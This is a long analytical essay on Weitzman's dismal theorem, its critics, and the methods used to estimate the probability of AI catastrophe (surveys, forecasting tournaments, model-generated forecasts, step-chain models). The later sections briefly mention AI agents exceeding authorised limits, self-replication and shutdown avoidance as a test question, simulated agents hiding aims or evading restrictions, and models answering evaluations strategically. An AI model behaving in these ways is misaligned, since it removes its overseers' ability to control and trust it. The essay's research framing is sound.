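Weitzman's utility function is U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), where C is consumption and the constant η measures risk aversion. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is then C^(−η). Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible η, so halving people's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them. Since Y = ln C, marginal utility is e^(−2Y), which rises 7.4-fold each time Y falls by one.

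Weitzman asks how much present consumption people would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. Apart from a discount for time, the answer is expected marginal utility, which is the sum of the marginal utilities of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls but marginal utility rises, so whether the sum is finite depends on which changes faster.

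The probability density of the Student-t with nine degrees of freedom falls by a factor of about 740 between 10 and 20 units below the centre, while marginal utility rises by a factor of 485 million. Outcomes around 20 units down therefore contribute far more to the sum than those around 10, those around 30 contribute more still, and the total grows without limit. If s were known to be 1, the density would fall by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ over the same range, and the total would be 7.4.

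More data do not remove the divergence. A thousand observations would raise the exponent to 999, but an exponential eventually exceeds any fixed power. Weitzman proves the result for almost any distribution of unknown scale, not only the bell curve. This includes distributions with a fixed worst case at each scale, because the worst case becomes more extreme as the scale grows.

He called this the dismal theorem. Unless something limits the loss, there is no limit to what people would pay to avoid the tail. At the time, climate economists mostly argued about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits. Weitzman thought that dispute might be secondary, because an infinite loss stays infinite at any ordinary discount rate.

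### A floor under consumption

The infinity comes from outcomes that make little sense. Twenty units below the centre, consumption would be two billionths of today's, and nobody would be alive to value any more of it. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone starves, and derives it from the value of a statistical life. Economists infer this value from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Someone who pays $1,000 to lower that risk by 1 in 10,000 values a statistical life at $10 million.

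Let λ be this value in multiples of yearly consumption. With an η of 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). Weitzman puts λ at roughly 100 for an individual. He thinks it must be much higher for civilisation or for life on Earth, and he tries 1,000. The table shows how the answer changes with λ. Its middle columns show how much outcomes at or below the floor add to expected marginal utility, with today's marginal utility set to 1 and the distributions from the previous table centred on today's consumption.

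| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Added under the bell curve | Added under the Student-t | Payment to remove a 0.5% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.02 | 6.4 | 33% of consumption |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.000002 | 35 | 83% of consumption |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | under 10⁻¹¹ | 350 | 98% of consumption |

Under the bell curve, the choice of floor hardly matters, and it matters even less as the floor gets lower. Under the Student-t, each tenfold increase in λ multiplies the contribution by between five and ten, with no sign of levelling off. Weitzman hopes, at best, that an analyst can guess λ to within a factor of ten, which is too imprecise to say much about the result.

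The 83% in the last column is Weitzman's own example, and the other two figures follow from the same formula, λq/(1 + λq), where q is the probability of extinction. A tenfold error in q has the same effect as a tenfold error in λ. The formula uses a single probability for a single event, so a large λ and a q of half a percent are enough to justify an enormous payment without any argument about the shape of a distribution's tail.

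Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, made a similar calculation with American figures. He valued a statistical life at $10 million, or 200 years of income at $50,000 a year. If greenhouse gases reached 800 parts per million, one of his distributions gave a 1-in-20 chance of at least 10°C of warming. Assuming that much warming would kill everyone, each person should be willing to pay ten years' income to avoid the risk. He admitted that the calculation had serious flaws. The disaster would be centuries away, which lowers the figure, but it would kill everyone rather than one person, which raises it. He had no good way to determine the size of either correction.

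### What the argument has to know already

Weitzman noticed that fat tails and ambiguity are connected as grounds for caution, because structural uncertainty about s produces the fat tail. He suggested that decision theory may not need a separate dislike of ambiguity for open-ended catastrophes, because expected utility already makes people far more averse to an unknown s than to a known one. On this view, asking whether the uncertainty is a fat tail or ambiguity poses a false choice.

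Weitzman's argument requires knowing the distribution's shape at any given width and having a prior over the widths, even though the true width is unknown. Someone who sees no grounds for choosing a prior cannot do the averaging that produces the Student-t. They are left with many distributions of Y, some with a higher chance of disaster than others, and need a decision rule that works without a single prior.

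The result also depends heavily on the choice of prior. Weitzman makes the prior probability of each s proportional to s^(−k), the only form that gives the same answer in any unit of measurement. A high k makes large values of s very improbable, but no k makes them improbable enough for the sum to converge. He acknowledges in a footnote that a prior falling faster than any power would give a finite answer. A simple case is a hard cap on s. With an η of 2, a cap of 1 limits expected marginal utility to 7.4, a cap of 2 to about 3,000 and a cap of 3 to about 66 million. Observations that suggest an s near 1 are little help in choosing between caps of 2 and 3. Weitzman regarded this as the same lesson in another form, but it is also a concession that the result depends on a judgment about values of s that nobody has observed, much as the climate tail beyond the 95% limit depends on the prior.

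### Uncertainty about how fast the tail thins

Weitzman (2012), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, gives a simpler version of the argument that needs no utility function. Suppose two scientists agree on the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. One believes this chance halves with every further degree, the other that it halves with every two degrees. Both tails are thin. At 14.5°C, the first scientist's probability has fallen to 1/1,024 of its starting value and the second's to 1/32. For someone who trusts them equally, the average is 1.6% of the starting value, and 97% of that average comes from the second scientist. This share grows at higher sensitivities, so the rate at which the average falls gets closer to the second scientist's slower rate.

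Weitzman's general rule is that uncertainty about the rate of thinning fattens the combined tail. If the rate follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that must be positive, averaging many exponential tails produces a power law. He fitted this model to interviews with 14 climate scientists, who had each named the sensitivities they thought had a 25% and a 5% chance of being exceeded. The gap between each scientist's two values ranged from 0.6 to 4°C. The fitted exponent was about 5.5. Given a sensitivity above 4.5°C, the chance that it exceeds 10°C was 0.25% at the average rate of thinning but 1.7% once he allowed for the scientists' disagreement. The chance that it exceeds 12°C rose from 0.03% to 0.66%.

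The fattening at moderate distances comes from the interviews, but the power law in the extreme tail again reflects the choice of a mathematical family. Even the most worried of the 14 scientists had a rate of thinning well above zero, and an average of 14 exponential tails eventually falls exponentially at the slowest of their rates. The power law appears because the gamma distribution includes slower rates than any of the scientists suggested.

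Weitzman conceded at the end of the paper that his approach would draw plenty of legitimate criticisms from people who think aversion to ambiguity should override Bayesian reasoning when probabilities are this uncertain.

### Nordhaus on the conditions for divergence

The economist William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, became Weitzman's main critic. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), he accepted that the choice of distribution deserves more care but found that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions that exclude many kinds of uncertainty. He developed the point in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

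A fat tail does not always make expected marginal utility diverge. Suppose that consumption itself, and not its logarithm, has the power-law tail, so that the probability of falling below a fraction c of today's consumption shrinks as c^a. Expected marginal utility is then finite whenever a is greater than η. Nordhaus estimated the exponent a from ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was 4.2 for falls of more than about 15% and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Both are greater than Weitzman's η of 2, so neither tail is fat enough to make expected marginal utility diverge.

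The margin is slim for the worst collapses, because that estimate is uncertain by 0.75 either way and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National collapses are also an imperfect guide to a global one, because a ruined country can still receive aid and trade with its neighbours. But the comparison shows how strong Weitzman's assumption is that the logarithm of consumption has a power-law tail. A fall to 0.01% of today's consumption is about 180 times rarer than a fall to 1% under the Student-t used above, and about 250 million times rarer with Nordhaus's exponent of 4.2. Nordhaus saw little reason to believe in the particular distribution that produces the theorem.

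Nordhaus also objected to the utility function. If marginal utility is infinite at zero consumption, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would otherwise reduce consumption to zero, even if the chance of a collision were one in ten billion or far smaller. Societies in fact tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same kind of function in his own models, and that the infinity was a "side show". Capping utility or cutting off the tail removes it, but the finite answer then depends on where the cap or cut goes, and nobody has good evidence for where to put it.

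### Bounded losses

Researchers have since tested that reply by imposing bounds. Their results, collected in a survey by Conte and Kelly, differ widely because the bounds apply to different things. Christopher Costello and colleagues capped the temperature. When they raised the cap from 20 to 50°C, willingness to pay to eliminate all climate damage stayed within 3–5% of consumption. Stephen Newbold and Adam Daigneault instead put a floor under consumption. Preventing all warming was worth 10% of consumption a year with the floor at 0.5% of today's level, and 99% with the floor at one ten-millionth.

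The temperature cap makes so little difference because Costello and colleagues assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only a fifth of output. Nordhaus's model has a similar damage curve, in which 10°C costs 19%. Weitzman calculated that if the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, damage of this size would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is like lowering the growth rate from 2% to 1.9%. He considered this implausible for a climate beyond anything in human experience. With such a mild damage curve, even a fat tail for temperature has almost no effect on policy. The tail that matters is therefore the one for welfare, and Nordhaus's argument from ice cores that sensitivity cannot exceed about 12°C limits only the temperature.

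Conte and Kelly argue that the exact figure matters less in practice. In Nordhaus's model, eliminating carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of world output. If people should be willing to pay more than that to remove the risk, they should stop emitting, and it makes little difference whether the true figure is 10% or 99%. Estimates can therefore vary enormously without changing the decision, provided that the remedy is cheap enough and works.

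The theorem shows that the expected loss can be enormous, but not what to do about it. Nordhaus observed that a policy is worth paying for only if it changes the outcome. If no available policy could stop the very largest asteroids, the chance that one will hit should not affect what anybody does. Later models support him. In Antony Millner's work, modest emission cuts are enough if they thin the tail effectively, but the willingness to pay for them becomes infinite if they thin it poorly. Weitzman added that remedies can also have bad tails, such as the chance that carbon dioxide stored underground escapes.

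Nordhaus and Weitzman ended up closer than their exchange suggests. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply. Weitzman wanted economists to keep doing such analyses, but to try many assumptions about the extremes and be much less confident in the results. He never gave a figure for how much the world should spend.

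### When a thin tail is just as alarming

Robert Pindyck doubted that the distinction between fat and thin tails matters as much as either man supposed. He put a limit on marginal utility and, as Conte and Kelly report, constructed cases where people should pay more to avoid a thin-tailed risk than a fat-tailed one.

Weitzman's own figures show how this can happen. In his 2011 article he fitted a bell curve and a power law to the same two facts about climate sensitivity, a 50% chance that it exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. He then calculated the eventual warming if greenhouse gases settled at 700 parts per million:

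| Eventual warming | Power law | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5°C | 25% | 29% |
| At least 10°C | 3.2% | 0.1% |

The fat-tailed distribution puts more probability than the bell curve on warming above 10°C, but less on warming above 5°C. If 5°C is already about as bad as things can get, the bell curve gives the larger expected loss. If losses instead rise in two steps, at 5°C and 10°C, the fat tail gives the larger expected loss only when 10°C is more than about 2.3 times as bad as 5°C.

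Pindyck's objection is strong for an outcome such as human extinction, because no outcome could cause more deaths. Once the worst outcome has a fixed size, its total probability matters rather than how quickly still larger losses become rare. Weitzman could still reply that someone has to decide where the limit lies, and that the answer will depend on that decision.

### Learning and time

The dismal theorem holds for any finite number of observations, but if consumption has a floor, learning reduces the danger. The probability of an outcome five units out is 1 in 2,700 after ten observations, 1 in 86,000 after 31 and 1 in 820,000 after 101, approaching the bell curve's 1 in 3.5 million. The tail remains a power law, but it contains less probability as observations accumulate.

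Nordhaus argued that if climate sensitivity turned out to be extremely high, temperatures would climb fast within about fifty years, and governments could change course. Weitzman answered that the climate system reacts too slowly for waiting to be safe. By his reading of the research, if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 a century later and 500 after a thousand years.

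Simulations partly support Nordhaus. David Kelly and Zhuo Tan modelled a planner who learns about an uncertain feedback by observing temperatures. The planner cuts emissions more than usual at first, but the tail thins considerably within a few decades, and the best policy soon comes close to the one for a known climate. Slow feedbacks take longer to detect but also to cause harm. Upper estimates of climate sensitivity have also fallen since 2009, before the warming they describe has occurred.

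All of this assumes that warning signs arrive before the damage and leave time to act on them. Weitzman granted that climate change probably offers more chance to learn along the way than a biotechnology disaster would.

### Runaway computers and other catastrophes

If ignorance alone can fatten a tail, the argument seems to apply to every poorly understood danger. Weitzman recognized this problem and named other candidates besides climate change: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves), pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He wrote that each might deserve its own analysis, but that this would not justify ignoring climate change.

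He then explained why climate worried him most, while allowing that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He compared risks by how much prior knowledge and evidence limit the tail. Genetically modified crops might spread their genes into the wild, but countless combinations of genes have already arisen through evolution, and artificial ones are unlikely to outcompete the survivors. For asteroids, astronomers know many of the orbits and have a record of past collisions, so the probability of a huge impact is both very low and fairly well known. The release of so much greenhouse gas so quickly has no precedent, and he knew of no comparable principle or record that would limit the probability of extreme effects.

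Weitzman included computers in his 2009 list and again in 2011, as "runaway rogue computers", but did not apply this test to them. He gave no probability, no mechanism and no reason for ranking them below climate change. Nordhaus also mentioned "robotic enslavement" only briefly, beside asteroids, as an exotic possibility. By Weitzman's test, a danger with no precedent and no known limit is more like climate change than asteroids.

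Climate change also stood out to Weitzman because there were published numbers for it. He averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeded 7°C. After adding a rough allowance for greenhouse gases that warming soils and seabeds might release, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures unbelievably crude, but he knew of no similar "smoking gun" for any other catastrophe.

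Nordhaus objected to averaging the studies' upper limits. If one study has ten observations and another has ten thousand, the average is far too high, because the larger study should almost entirely determine the result. Weitzman answered that the 22 studies were rival models, not samples from a single model, and that even a 2% chance of exceeding 6.4°C would disturb him. The later estimates, which combine the evidence more as Nordhaus wanted, have made Weitzman's leading example less alarming, and he had no numbers for runaway computers.

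## Where estimates of AI catastrophe come from

Many people have since estimated how likely the danger is that Weitzman called runaway computers. The estimates come from interviews, surveys, forecasting tournaments, calculations that multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps, and a dashboard where AI models post new forecasts every week. Every method relies on judgment at the decisive point, but the methods differ in whether an estimate could be shown to be wrong, and how soon.

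### Individual statements and surveys

No standard method exists for calculating p(doom), the probability of AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that each figure reflects the speaker's own view of matters such as how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond. Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence against a figure such as 10%. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, one who puts extinction by 2100 at 10% and another at 0.1%. If humanity is still around in 2101, Bayes's rule moves that trust only from 50:50 to 47:53.

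Surveys collect estimates from many people instead of relying on one person's. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, without setting a deadline. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%. The gap between median and mean matters because expected losses depend on the mean, and the more worried half of the researchers accounts for at least five sixths of it.

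The result also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question among the audience at a public event at Harvard. Attendees had chosen to come, the wording was slightly different, and AI had improved for more than two years in the meantime. A better sample can show that a survey misreports what researchers believe, but not whether they are right.

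*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds. The experts estimated that, if current practice continued, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Their estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be 85% or more, so five years without one would be strong evidence against the panel's estimates.

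Saeri and colleagues use "catastrophic" in a much weaker sense, however. It covers a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions. At Weitzman's $10 million per statistical life, $100 billion is equivalent to only 10,000 lives. They describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on global risks, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and wrote out their reasons. According to Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%,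 and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, respectively.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so it used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate predictors got the highest scores. High scorers were less worried. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people.

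Hadshar points out that the superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They and the experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters' advantage therefore doesn't show that the most accurate people worry least. Reciprocal scoring comes close to rewarding the habit Keynes described, copying everyone else's average judgment.

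The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-range questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

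A survey after the tournament suggests how much this should change the long-range estimates. When participants were asked to assume that AI able to cheaply replace all human labour arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Faster progress should therefore worry both groups more, but it would narrow the gap between them only from ninefold to sixfold. The rest of the disagreement is about what happens once such AI exists, and the 38 questions provide no evidence on that.

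### An attempt to settle the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute next tried to find out why the two sides disagreed, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned experts. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read, argued online and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

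At the start, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. On average, they expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-percentage-point gap, which would leave roughly 95% of the disagreement in place.

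Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, whereas their medians on the narrower question had differed more than a hundredfold.

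The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from how often more intelligent species have wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. These starting points are Bayesian priors. People with different priors about climate sensitivity eventually moved towards similar estimates because of evidence from ice ages, clouds and thermometers. The two groups' eight weeks of discussion about AI produced almost nothing that would bring their estimates together in this way.

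### Two forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public in regular waves. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

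In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project in which Harford saw some promise. Each AI model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes. The published figure is the median of four models. The table sets both beside the tournament:

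| Probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts of 2026 seem less worried about AI catastrophe than those of 2022, even though AI had advanced faster than the tournament's forecasters expected. The two groups consist of different people, so the difference is not evidence of a trend.

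The LEAP medians for both 2050 and 2100 vary fivefold with the pace of AI progress. By 2030 people will know roughly which scenario came true, and the range should narrow. But that would not test the 2% and 10% estimates, because they are opinions about what would follow from each scenario.

LEAP also covers smaller harms, where forecasts can be tested sooner. The median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gives 70%, whereas in the tournament superforecasters gave lower odds of extinction than experts did.

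The estimates from AIRO's four models differ by about as much as those for LEAP's two scenarios. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives estimates for 2050 that range from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The estimates also depend on the assumed pace of progress. When the institute told each model to assume that the best AI system of March 2027 would reach the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast on a general capability index, the estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The published numbers can change with each weekly run, which may be why Harford's figure for 2050 was below 5% although the launch figure was 6%.

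The institute argues for considering AI models' estimates because one model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But that benchmark scores questions with known answers, and whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 isn't yet known. The models' estimates also aren't independent evidence. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey's question, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' had, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models were probably repeating published opinion. AIRO's models can look up the LEAP results before they answer, so any agreement between the two may add little evidence.

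Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is somewhat circular. They worry that more capable models may recognize an evaluation and answer strategically.

### Neither a reference class nor a theory

Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the best-known attack on all such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster's only solid options for convincing a sceptic are a reference class, the group of similar instances that Knight required, or a theory that people trust enough to calculate from. A forecaster with neither can offer only a subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess.

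Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by counting animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents, but none of these involved a machine more intelligent than its makers.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for events that have never happened. It starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). Here are three ways to count, with a round ten assumed for major technologies:

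| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A year of AI research since 1956 | 70 | 51% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
| A major new technology, with AI as the next one | 10 | 8% for a catastrophe from AI |
| A year of human existence | 300,000 | 0.02% for extinction from any cause by 2100 |

The highest estimate is about 2,000 times the lowest, and we can't tell from the historical record which way of counting is right. We could at least discredit a high rate as years pass. The first row implies an even chance of disaster by 2100, so each decade without one lowers the estimated rate.

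Theory works better for asteroids than for AI. Astronomers can work out how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations of how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these calculations far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the calculations don't address whether people would lose control of the resulting AI.

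Researchers who read the written rationales from the 2022 tournament hoped to find quantitative models but found speculation. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times lower.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that if the reasoning behind a forecast can't justify it, the forecaster's record on other questions can't either. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F and G answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many answers it takes before F has a 95% chance of the better average score.

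G makes mistakes on only one question in a hundred, and they barely lower its score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a nearly impossible event fails to happen, F scores about 0 and G scores ln(0.99), or about −0.01. F's average lead over all questions is 0.01²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck can change the scores by much more than F's lead over G. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N questions is typically off by √(0.1/N). For a million questions this is about 0.0003, more than ten times F's lead. For a hundred million it is about 0.00003, roughly as large as the lead. They conclude that telling F and G apart would take on the order of a hundred million questions. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

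These numbers are enormous largely because F and G face different questions, so each has separate luck, and because G makes no mistake on 99% of the questions. If both answered the same questions, their luck would cancel out wherever they agreed, and by the same arithmetic about 110,000 questions would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would do. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million is even easier to detect. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one such event in 300 independent cases.

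Asking forecasters several hundred questions about rare events can therefore reveal whether they habitually exaggerate small risks. But a good record on dam failures and volcanic eruptions might not carry over to AI. This is again the problem of the missing reference class, which I think is the more serious of the two objections.

Defenders of forecasting answer that officials will judge the risk anyway, and that without numbers they will use words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers also allow people to follow changes in opinion and see who is repeatedly surprised. The crowd's probability on the forecasting site Metaculus that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, when many commentators still expected no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The critics also rely on an estimate that has no reference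 class, since Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction.

The defence is right about wording, but numbers can mislead too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. The Ukraine example gives the defence less support, because that question had an answer within months. Both sides can accept forecasts of nearer events. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting AI milestones and economic effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends naming in advance the observations that should change a plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help.

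### Multiplying the steps

Another way to connect a forecast with observations is to divide the catastrophe into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070, in an argument that Hadshar summarises. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that plans and acts strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
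| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power in unintended ways | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, with damage on the order of $1 trillion | 65% |
| All four | 14% |

Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which implies about a 37% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would become a permanent disaster. Few people could defend their estimate of any one step to within ten points. Lowering each of the four percentages by ten points would reduce their product, the chance of that damage, from 14% to 6%, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 25%.

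The advantage of splitting the estimate into conditions is that people can observe whether some of them have been met. Someone who thinks today's AI agents already meet the first two should multiply only the probabilities of the last two, which gives 26%. There is no comparable evidence for checking those later probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps also gives the wrong answer if the modeller ignores how the steps depend on one another. If two steps each have a 10% chance, the chance of both is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models of AI risk assume independence, although an AI that is good at one stage of an attack will probably be good at the others. Modelling the links is laborious because five quantities have ten pairs to consider, and ten quantities have 45.

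The most detailed models of this kind are of cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, each for a different type of attack. They multiply the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, expected damage would roughly double.

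Murray and colleagues took the values without AI from threat reports and past cases. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the values in one of the models would change if AI reached certain scores on two hacking benchmarks, and used language models playing experts to produce estimates at scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their method is still progress because it translates a test score into a loss, while most published work stops at the score, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

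People can check parts of such a model. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. But even with an accurate model of ransomware, we wouldn't know how likely AI is to kill 800 million people. Murray's group used a standard catalogue of steps for cyberattacks, but Jackson and colleagues know of none for loss of control. They also warn that a model covering only some of the paths to disaster gives a lower bound on the risk.

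Some modellers have given up on exact probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a scheme that sorts likelihood and harm into bands spanning orders of magnitude. This approach resembles the one in Curry's argument about climate sensitivity.

### Incidents with AI agents

Between May and September 2026, leading AI developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents exceeded what the operators had authorised. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated the largest case as an early warning of loss of human control. The panel called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine.

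These incidents bear on the middle of Carlsmith's chain, because they make it harder to argue that developers can easily build useful agents that stay within their limits. They are weaker evidence that such behaviour could grow into a trillion dollars of damage, and weaker still that damage on that scale would lead to mass death. In 2023 the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory, and these incidents are at least that kind of evidence. The LEAP survey closed on 10 June, too early to reflect much of this evidence.

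Estimating a probability from incidents requires knowing how often agents ran without trouble. Jackson and colleagues add that reports often leave out which AI system was involved and what it did, and that developers may prefer to publicise their successes. Benchmarks record both successes and failures, but under artificial conditions.

Researchers can't safely set off a real loss of control to see whether their warning signs work. So *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests its risk score on simulated failures in closed environments, such as agents sabotaging rivals, hiding their aims or cooperating to get around restrictions. The score would be hard to trust elsewhere if it couldn't predict these, but even if it succeeds, someone still has to judge how closely the simulations resemble the real world.

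### Expert judgment about the climate

Climate research relies on expert probabilities too, as in the 14 interviews that Weitzman used. But those scientists were estimating a physical quantity that others were measuring by different methods, so a colleague could check a high estimate against evidence from ice ages or clouds. Weather forecasters also weight each model by how well it has predicted so far. AIRO can't do this for catastrophes, because none has occurred, and it gives its four models equal weight.

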